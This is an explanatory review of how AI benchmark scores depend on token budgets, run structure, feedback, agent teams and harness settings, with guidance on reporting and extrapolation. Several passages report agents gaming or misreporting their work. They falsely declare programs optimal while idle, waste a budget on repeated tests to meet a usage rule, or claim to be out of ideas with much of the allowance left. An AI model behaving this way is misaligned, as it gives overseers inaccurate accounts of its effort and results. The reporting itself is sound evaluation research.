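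Readers of a published score often cannot tell where it lies on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that described tests on these benchmarks, including company announcements, leaderboards and research papers, and found that 42 of the sources gave no token limit.

### Two figures for software tasks

AISI's summary of this research seems to contradict the table. It reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and it names TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points for those benchmarks.

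Most of the difference comes from the starting budget. AISI started at 1 million tokens, while the gains in the table start at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Those benchmarks limit time or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues based the starting budgets on an estimate of how many tokens the models would use within the most generous published limits. By that point, the models had made most of the gains that AISI counted. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two comparisons don't overlap, because AISI's ends at 10 million tokens, below the table's starting point.

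AISI's percentages are also probably relative to the starting score, not in percentage points. AISI reports an improvement of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, but McFadyen and colleagues found gains of less than 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam over compute ranges at least as wide. The models solved about two thirds of the software tasks at the full budget, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

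A model's score on these software benchmarks with a million tokens is therefore probably well below what it can achieve with more. An evaluator using SWE-Bench Pro has little reason to exceed 16 million tokens, at least with this harness.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model may score higher than an older one because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often or, at a limited budget, needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these changes separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

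Two models can have the same score and be useful for different things. On ten tasks, a model that solves five every time and never solves the others scores 50%, and so does a model that solves all ten half the time. A company automating routine work might prefer the first because it can find out which tasks to trust the model with. A mathematician with ten open problems would prefer the second, since one correct proof of each is enough.

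The team estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The next table gives the resulting differences between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| **Capture the flag** | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
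| **TerminalBench** | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| **HealthBench** | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | +3.5 points | +10 points | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. This fits the mathematics results well, since the newer models solved far more of the FrontierMath problems without clearly using less compute on each. It fits the cybersecurity results less well, because the newest models needed only a quarter of the output tokens. On the 27 cybersecurity tasks that every model could solve, the newest models still used about 60% fewer tokens. Only four FrontierMath problems were solved by every model, too few for the same comparison.

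Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. It also concluded that newer models gain more from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues' data support this for the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, but show little or no such trend on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

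Reach is the most relevant of these measures for unsolved problems, but its definition suits them badly. It requires two successes, which makes sense on an ordinary benchmark but would exclude a famous conjecture that a model had proved once. It also uses too few runs to detect rare successes reliably. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in each run, all five runs will fail 59% of the time. Even with ten runs, the model will succeed at least twice only about a quarter of the time.

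On an open problem, the curve of success rate against compute stays at zero until the first success, so it doesn't show whether the model needs twice the compute or has no chance with any amount. OpenAI measured and plotted how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of compute, but only after it had verified the proof.

### Which answer counts

The method of McFadyen and colleagues counts a run as successful as soon as any submission is correct. In the runs without feedback, the model was not told which submission was correct. A patient who receives six pieces of medical advice, only one of them right, would have trouble knowing which to follow. Repeated submissions also allow guessing. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 1 to 20, twelve different guesses have a 60% chance of including it. The team removed multiple-choice questions from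 Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

To test how much this rule mattered, the team rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The team reports no drop in score on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it. This can be true only if the last submission is the one scored. In the study's figures, the success rate without feedback rose by 12.7 points after the first submission, so counting only the first must lower the score by that amount. The same calculation gives a drop of 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 8.4 on TerminalBench and 5.3 on FrontierMath.

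The stricter rules did not change the study's findings about when one long run does better than several short ones. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. The curves remain a reasonable guide to how performance changes with compute, but the scores are higher than anyone could expect without a way to recognise the right answer.

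Crediting any correct submission is fair for the book colouring problem, because the verifier can find one correct colouring among a thousand wrong ones with almost no compute. But if a system produces fifty informal proofs of a conjecture and one is correct, mathematicians might need months to find it. An evaluator should then count only the proof the system selects, or include the work of checking all fifty. McFadyen and colleagues left the tokens used by their judging model out of the totals. This makes little difference for short answers but could make a large difference for proofs.

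### Tokens, money or time

The same runs can produce different curves, depending on what the evaluator puts on the horizontal axis. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a fast mode in Codex that generated tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Turning on fast mode doesn't change a curve plotted against tokens. It moves a curve plotted against time to the left, which makes the model look better, and a curve plotted against money to the right, which makes the model look worse.

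Token counts work well for comparing runs of one model but are less reliable for comparing models from different companies. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up software, warns that companies differ in how they split text into tokens and count reasoning, so it treats its token counts as a record of use and not as a standard measure of compute. A token from a large model also generally takes more computation than one from a small model.

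Measuring compute in money lets the evaluator compare different models with each other and with people, and include other costs, such as running experiments. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares people and agents by finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. In its example, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour.

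The METR researcher Joel Becker and a co-author argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that comparisons with people are often unfair to the models. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, each agent run costs at most a few dollars, while the same work would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

Equal token counts can cost very different amounts because token types differ in price, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) points out. At OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-5.5, 10 million tokens would cost $50 if all were uncached input and $300 if all were output. OpenAI also charged half the standard rate for work that could wait and 2.5 times the standard rate for priority work, so the price of an identical run could vary fivefold. If an evaluator publishes only a cost, readers can't update the curve when prices change.

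AISI's partner Irregular, a security company, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI proposes choosing the budget that minimizes it. In the example with five runs, a limit of 10 million tokens gives three successes for 30.5 million tokens in total, or about 10 million each. A limit of 50 million gives four successes for 90.5 million, or about 23 million each. The smaller limit is better for a company with plenty of similar tasks. Somebody trying to solve one famous problem might need the larger limit, because the only success that matters may be one that takes more than 10 million tokens.

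Elapsed time matters when there is a deadline, but it can rank systems in the opposite order from token count. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared a model answering AIME problems directly with the same model in a harness called OpenCode. With the harness, the model wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens but took 49.6% longer, including time spent running tools and waiting for the system. On GPQA, a different model used more tokens but took less time with a different harness than without it.

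The time an agent is allowed can also differ greatly from the time it uses. Becker and his co-author note that on PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, several agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Plotting their scores at ten hours would suggest that they had used all ten hours. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this problem by recording how many tokens a run had used when it succeeded.

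Evaluators can plot the same runs against several axes instead of choosing one. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, plots its runs against time, cost, number of actions and tokens. This takes little extra work if the harness records all four measures, but two of the 56 set-ups in the main test had no token counts.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single benchmark scores obscure trends in capability and that evaluators should publish performance as a function of compute. For example, GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, look almost equally good from their scores alone. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. The scores were 81.8% and 79.0% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and 52.2% and 52.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with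 tools.

OpenAI adds that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and two other coding tests. The two SWE-Bench Pro scores therefore lie at different points on the horizontal axis. OpenAI gave no token counts with these scores, but suppose that GPT-5.4 used 2 million tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 1 million. We can't tell from the published scores how GPT-5.4 would do with 1 million. If its curve was still steep there, it might score only 50%, and the gap would be 8.6 points instead of 0.9. If the curve was already flat, the gap would still be 0.9, and GPT-5.5 would be doing the same work with half the tokens.

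Comparing the models by cost could give a different result, because OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.5. If the price per token had doubled, for example, GPT-5.5 would have to use less than half as many tokens to be cheaper. OpenAI says the model is much more token-efficient, but a customer would need both token counts and prices to work out which model is better value on a given task.

Two models' curves can also cross, so that the model that scores higher with a small budget scores lower with a large one. *Budget Internalization* trained models to answer within a small, fixed number of tokens, which made them more accurate near that limit. But one model trained with a limit of 1,000 tokens scored 9 points lower than the original model on programming problems when both could use 64,000 tokens.

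A fixed budget can still be useful for tracking progress. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its capture-the-flag tasks when it compares them over time, because without the limit the newest models solve nearly everything and the test no longer separates them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed it.

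## One long attempt, many attempts or a team

An evaluator can use a budget of 10 million tokens for one run of 10 million, ten separate runs of 1 million, or ten agents that read one another's notes while they work. The total is the same, but the scores can differ widely, and the best choice depends on the task and the model.

### Independent attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p in a single run. The chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

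1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of independent runs (p = 2%) has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 runs (k = 100).

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark average of 2% may mean that the model always solves the same 2% of the tasks, in which case more runs would not solve any others.

If a single run has no chance of success, extra runs are wasted, and even a hundred failures do not rule out a 1% chance per run. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, 15 hard coding tasks. When the model wrote more and more programs for each task and the official tests were used to select any that worked, its score levelled off at 13 tasks (86.7%). With the same number of tokens, it solved all 15 when it could see which test had failed and revise its program. Li and Shi conclude that even a perfect verifier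 cannot select a program that the model never writes. The difference is only two tasks, and the tests that guided the revisions also determined the final score, which made revision easier than it would be in most real work.

The formula also assumes that there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. Without one, extra attempts add very little, as with the mathematics problems in *Large Language Monkeys*.

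Where a verifier exists, independent attempts can beat an agent that has tools. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) tested several models on 216 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, with at most $2 or 50 model calls per problem. One method repeatedly asked the model for a complete program without letting it run any code. A second spent the whole budget on one run of SWE-agent, a harness in which the model can write, run and debug programs, and a third divided the budget among three such runs. The first method solved more problems at any given cost or number of calls. It also had more chances, because it succeeded if any of its programs passed, while each agent run seems to have submitted a single program, so the gap would be smaller in a contest that penalises wrong submissions.

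Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

For example, suppose a single call costs 10 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, while an agent run costs $2 and succeeds half the time. The values are about 0.51 and 0.35, so the calls are better. Twenty calls also cost $2, and at least one of them succeeds 64% of the time. The agent would need a success rate above 64% to be worth its price. But if a single call can never solve the problem, its value is zero, and an agent with any chance of success is better. On an open problem, nobody knows either probability in advance.

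### One long run or ten short ones

A longer run helps when the steps of a solution build on each other, as when an agent repairs a nearly correct colouring, because a new run starts from nothing. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between successful runs. If successes usually take about 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will probably all fail. An evaluator therefore can't use p measured on long runs to predict the result of many short ones.

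McFadyen and colleagues re-analysed their recorded runs to compare one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it. The last column of the table gives the total budget at which ten runs started to do better than one long run.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
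| **TerminalBench** | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| **HealthBench** | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, where the model works with tools and files, one long run did better until the budget was close to its largest. On the other two, where the model only writes answers, ten short runs were soon far ahead. HealthBench scores are continuous, so the team counted an answer as a success if it beat the median score. A single run therefore succeeds about 50% of the time by construction, and the 78.4% means that the best of ten answers usually beats the median.

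The table also compares runs by the tokens they were allowed, not the tokens they used. Many runs ended early because the model kept repeating an answer. Ten such runs can together use far more tokens than one, so some of the advantage of ten runs probably comes from using more of the allowed tokens.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with a single run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence because it covers only twelve problems, but it fits the idea that newer models make better use of a long run.

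### Why long runs stall

Long runs are expensive because the model processes the history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent writes or receives 200,000 tokens over 200 steps but processes about 20 million. Caching makes most of the processed tokens cheaper, and compaction shortens the history, but neither stops an agent from returning to its early ideas.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of the same agent on one programming task. The runs' scores levelled off at values ranging from 68.3 to 100, and much more compute did not close the gaps. The team then had a language model judge which submitted programs worked in similar ways, and used its judgments to map the programs. Each run tended to stay in one small region of the map, refining the approach it had started with.

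Their remedy starts four agents and continues with the best one. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the harness makes four copies of that agent's files and gives each copy to an agent with an empty conversation. The best of the four then continues alone. The team compared this method with a single run and with the best of four independent runs on 13 research and engineering tasks, using the same total budget. On a scale from the worst result on each task to the best, the single run averaged 0.47, the best of four 0.54, and the new method 0.78. A separate test on 11 of the tasks measured the effects of clearing the conversation and copying the files. The average was 0.45 with neither step, 0.55 with clearing alone, 0.57 with copying alone, and 0.71 with both.

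*Stateless Language Agents* describes a system that starts every model call with a fresh context. The harness stores all programs and results. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of them and assigns experiments to Workers, which receive only their own assignment, program and latest feedback. On a task about making a program run faster on a simulated processor, this system matched the final result of the best competing system with 93% fewer tokens. Each system had three runs on this task but only one on most others, because a single run could cost thousands of dollars.

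One of the competing systems showed how a long run can fail. Its agents kept their conversations even after a restart. In a run on a graphics-chip program, they made their last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued until they had used a billion. They repeatedly declared their programs optimal and used no tools in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. The token count alone would have overstated how much work they did.

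Short tests can also give the wrong ranking. On each of four large software tasks, the stateless system was behind its best competitor at 175 million tokens and ahead at 700 million. Letting Workers see other agents' work added only 5 to 11 processor cycles in tests of 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles in a full run of a billion tokens.

Many other agents stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, typically after about a third of the time. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77% of runs ended early. Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. Other runs of the same model that had similar scores at that point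 and continued gained another 5 to 7 points on average.

AutoLab and FrontierSWE both record scores during a run, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate what different restart rules would have achieved. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting an agent that was still working but had stopped improving did not help. On AutoLab, even after an agent had gone 30% of its budget without progress, letting it continue scored 6.2 points higher than starting a new run.

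A restart in Zheng and colleagues' calculation throws away the agent's files, whereas in *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai and colleagues keep the files and clear only the conversation. The two results therefore seem compatible, and both suggest that the accumulated work is worth keeping. Zheng and colleagues also found that the size of the next improvement depended on how far a run was behind the scores that others had reached on the task, not on how long it had been stuck. This finding is useful on a benchmark that many models have attempted, but an open problem may have no other scores to compare with.

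### Feedback during a run

An agent can better decide whether to continue if it knows whether its last answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models got about 24% of the questions right on the first try in both conditions. Further tries raised the success rate by 9.3 points without feedback, to about 33%, and by 25.2 points with it, to about 50%.

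The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback raised the gain from 12.7 to 16.0 points. The gain also rose from 5.3 to 7.5 on FrontierMath and from 8.4 to 12.4 on TerminalBench, but neither difference was statistically clear. Models that can run code already get some feedback from running it, which may be why an official verdict adds less. Feedback did help models improve in fewer submissions on TerminalBench, where they made 90% of their eventual gain within five submissions with feedback but needed up to 14 without it.

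The high score on Humanity's Last Exam depends on a source of correct verdicts that someone with a real academic question wouldn't have. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this kind of test mainly where such a source exists in practice, as with working code and formal proofs.

### Teams that share results

Independent runs cannot use each other's discoveries. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) let agents share files and a common log, with no manager and no fixed roles. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could switch to another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

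The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. Three communicating agents completed 4.6% of the games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Matching them took 13 independent agents. Five communicating agents completed 8.0%, the same as 33 independent agents. The communicating agents wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching their results with independent agents took about four to five times as many tokens again.

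These multiples rest on very few games. The teams of five completed only four of the 25 games, and two of those accounted for more than four fifths of their successes. In one of the two, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs, which is the clearest evidence that communication helps. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra complete the games easily, so using a team could improve their results only slightly here.

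Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first and nine for the second, while agent B would need eight and two. Working alone, each takes ten hours. If they share results, both move on after A's first hour, B finishes the second stage two hours later, and the team is done in three. In symbols, if X_ij is the time agent i needs for stage j, the times are

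T_independent = min_i (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

T_team = min_i X_i1 + min_i X_i2 + … + min_i X_im

The second is never larger than the first. The model assumes that agents can check each stage, pass it on without overhead and keep searching in different ways. If they all follow the same idea after sharing it, a team of five may search no better than one agent.

In a task about packing irregular pieces into a small rectangle, the best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.945 in three hours. The best of 60 single runs scored 0.883, although together they used as many agent-hours as the 20 teams. The best earlier result was 0.894. One agent in the top team suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to improve the score much. A second agent read the message, wrote a faster version and tried every orientation of each piece.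 A third then gave credit for touching the sides of the rectangle.

A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also beat the best known human result on compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits. Over 96 hours, the team reduced the program to 1,957 bytes at the required accuracy. The human version was 2,461 bytes, and the best version from the independent agents was 3,160.

Communication takes time and tokens before it improves results. In the compression task, the team was behind the independent agents for about the first hour. On LP85, when five agents shared the number of moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent. On TerminalBench, where agents often have no reliable measure of progress while they work, two communicating agents solved 60.7% of tasks and two independent agents solved 62.4%. That comparison used only a few runs, and it counted the independent pair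 as successful if either agent succeeded, while the communicating pair had to agree on one result.

Splitting agents into several teams can work better than running them independently or as one large team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of grouping 100 agents, each using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and working for 12 hours. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. On a task about writing a difficult mathematical proof in Lean, the best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best of the 100 independent agents scored 19.0.

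The explanation is that teamwork raises the average result, while separate attempts provide more chances of an unusually good one. If results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ √(2 ln N)

for large N. On a task about classifying items in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Exact values for the normal distribution predict a best score of about 82 from 100 agents and 92 from ten teams. The measured advantage of the teams was somewhat larger than that. A single team of 100 has a high average but only one chance. The model predicted which method would win on nine of the twelve tasks, and did badly where results were far from normal.

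On the same task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, at the same cost, gained 5.4 points. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models may benefit more from extra time. The 10,000 agents in the successful Navier–Stokes group worked as one team on a single attempt, so their success doesn't show whether a hundred teams of a hundred would have done better.

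The evidence on managers is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work, but *Stateless Language Agents* reports that without its Advisor, the system made less progress and parallel Workers often built the same feature. The result may depend on what the manager sees, since the harness prepared a summary for the Advisor at every step, but the two systems also used different models and budgets.

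### A two-week programming contest

AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, held in 2022, allows a comparison with people who had much longer than a day. Programmers had two weeks to write software that adds points to a grid by completing rectangles, with more credit for points far from the centre. Nobody knows the best possible score. Contestants could submit repeatedly and see their results, and few could have had help from AI agents at the time.

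Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness and GPT-5.5 in Codex have since attempted the same task, with five runs each of 24 hours and up to 100 million tokens per run. If an agent stopped early, the harness resumed its session. The comparison uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by how often they beat each other. Independent attempts provide a reference line for these ratings. If one side keeps the best of a attempts and the other the best of b attempts from the same source, the first wins with probability

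a / (a + b)

A side with twice as many attempts therefore wins two thirds of the time, and each doubling adds the same amount to its rating.

Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day they had levelled off and were gaining less than independent attempts would have. The best human contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead. *Stateless Language Agents* reports that Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents gained more than independent attempts at first but less later, so several shorter sessions could beat one long one.

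The human curves follow the top 10 and top 50 contestants in the final standings, which leaves out everyone who got stuck, while the agent curves include every run. The agents also never had two weeks to work, although their flat curves give little reason to expect that more time would have helped much.

Cai and colleagues later used the same task with a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra. Single runs averaged 23.7 on their scale and the best of four runs 20.7, but runs that used their method of copying the files and clearing the conversation averaged 57.5, and one reached 105.6. So at least some of the levelling off was due to how the harness organised the run, not to a fixed limit of the model. They did not compare these scores with the human contestants' scores, so it is unclear whether the newer model would have caught up.

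### Prompts, harness settings and disclosure

Changes to the prompt and harness can matter as much as a larger budget. In one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out the hidden preferences of an AI judge. It wrote instructions for a smaller model that produced poems, and it had a limited allowance for getting scores from the judge. Two changes together roughly doubled its final results at every size of allowance. The first was a prompt with the information that near-perfect scores were possible and a recommendation to test very different ideas. The second was a handoff in which the harness replaced the agent, each time it submitted its work, with a new agent that had the same files and a short summary.

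With an allowance of 1,000 scores, telling GPT-5.5 that high scores were possible was enough by itself to raise its result from 0.133 to 0.412. Cruder ways of demanding effort did not work as well. When the harness did not let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its allowance, the agent used it up on large batches of repeated tests. When the harness kept telling the agent to work harder, the agent declared in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas, and on average the runs had more than half their allowance left.

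The researchers designed these tasks, so they knew that good solutions existed. Nobody can honestly promise that about an open problem, although Anthropic's researcher got a similar effect on AES by telling Claude that models tend to give up too soon. An evaluator who tells a model that a problem is solvable is giving it a hint, and readers need to know about it.

A result such as "60% with 10 million tokens" is therefore incomplete. The evaluator has to state how many runs or agents shared the budget, whether they could communicate, how many tokens each was allowed and how many it used, and what ended each run. The evaluator should also state whether the model was told during the run if its answers were correct, and who or what chose the final answer. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting progress per hour worked as well as per hour allowed. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came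 sixth and seventh out of seven in progress per hour allowed, but first and second in progress per hour worked, because they usually stopped after about a fifth of their time.

The report should also include the full prompts, the harness settings and the number of versions the evaluator tried. If an evaluator tests twenty prompts on one model and publishes the best score, a second model tested with a single prompt may look weaker than it is.

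## Predicting performance on tasks and budgets too large to test

Even a fully documented result covers only the budgets and tasks that the evaluator had the resources to test. Ten runs of 50 million tokens on each of a hundred tasks can use 50 billion tokens, and timing people on week-long tasks takes a week of expert work per attempt. Evaluators therefore extrapolate from small budgets to large ones and from short tasks to long ones.

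### From small budgets to large ones

Since average scores tend to rise by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, it would be natural to suppose that the chance of success on every single task creeps up in the same way. Jorgensen and colleagues found that single tasks behave quite differently. Successful runs on the same task finish after similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success stays near zero until the budget approaches that number, then rises steeply. A simple curve with this shape is

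p(t) = c / (1 + (m/t)^s)

where t is the budget, m is the typical number of tokens the task needs, c is the success rate the model eventually reaches, and s sets the steepness. With s = 4, a budget of half of m gives 6% of the eventual success rate, and a budget of twice m gives 94%.

The average rises smoothly because tasks have different values of m. Suppose a model can solve 100 tasks whose typical token counts are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10,000 to 100 million. A quarter of the tasks lie between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, another quarter between 100,000 and 1 million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds about 25 points to the average, even though most individual tasks go from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a single tenfold increase.

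The straight line therefore depends partly on the task set. Extending it from 10 million tokens to 100 million assumes that about as many tasks become solvable in that range as in the ranges below. If none do, the line goes flat, however good the model is.

Jorgensen and colleagues motivate the steep curves by modelling an agent's progress as a random walk in which most steps lead towards the goal and some lead away from it. Over a long walk, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the number of steps needed to reach the goal varies fairly little relative to its average. Repeated short attempts are more like a process in which every token has the same small chance of bringing success. In such a process, a 90% chance of success would take 22 times as many tokens as a 10% chance. On the curve above with s = 4, it takes three times as many.

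If an evaluator limits each run to 1 million tokens, a run that succeeds after 200,000 tokens gives an exact figure for the tokens it needed. A run that reaches the limit without succeeding still provides information, because it must have needed more than 1 million tokens or would never have succeeded. Statisticians call this second kind of result censored. A Bayesian analysis can use both kinds. It starts with a range of plausible curves of performance against budget and gives more weight to those that make the observed results likely.

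Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or 26.75 billion in total. Short runs probably work for comparing models because a better model also does better on the easier tasks. Ranking two models is easier than predicting what either would score with 50 million tokens.

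Predicting which new tasks a model will solve is even harder. Suppose a model fails all 20 runs on each of two tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens per run. These results would be the same even if the model would solve the first task with 5 million tokens and could never solve the second. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% at 1 million tokens, and they put no upper limit on the rate at 50 million. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

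Results from older models don't help much, because a task they all failed could be just beyond their ability or far beyond it. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which additional tasks each new model will solve, and concluded that evaluators will have to keep testing with larger budgets. An evaluator might correctly forecast that a score will rise by five points without knowing which five tasks in a hundred will account for it, so the forecast is of little use to somebody interested in one particular task.

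### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a way to define minimum informative budgets, the smallest budgets at which a failure is evidence about the model and not just about the limit. Its approach is to raise the budget and check whether the model has stopped solving harder tasks. This check can mislead when few tasks fall in the range tested, since the model may show no improvement from 10 to 20 million tokens and then solve harder tasks at 30 million.

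The length of the task for a person gives another guide. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ≈ k · (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

If the exponent a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Suppose a one-hour task needs 5 million tokens. A 40-hour task would then need 66 million tokens if a is 0.7 and 200 million if a is 1.

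These figures are well below the billions of tokens that AISI gives for a week's work. AISI's round figures for a minute, an hour and a week rise faster than its own fitted curve, so they can only be rough orders of magnitude. The higher figure is safer for setting a limit, because an agent that succeeds early leaves the rest of its budget unused. The curve is also likely to be too low for hard tasks. It is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so a typical run needs more, and it leaves out every task that no agent solved. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens in this test on work that would take an engineer weeks.

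### METR's time horizon

The same measure of task length, the time a skilled person needs, is the basis of METR's best-known statistic. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR has the model attempt many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

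where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%.

The 80% horizon, the value of t at which p is 80%, is h · 4^(−1/β). With h = 8 hours, it is 2 hours if β = 1 but only half an hour if β = 0.5, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. METR's calculation ignores how long the agent itself works, which may be twenty minutes or a whole day for an agent with an eight-hour horizon.

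Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measured the human times for its earlier set of 228 tasks, which mostly involve software. People and agents received the same instructions, and the same program scored their work. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours would give 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not obtain a valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

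These data are sparsest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. She was discussing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remained to measure the limit of its ability.

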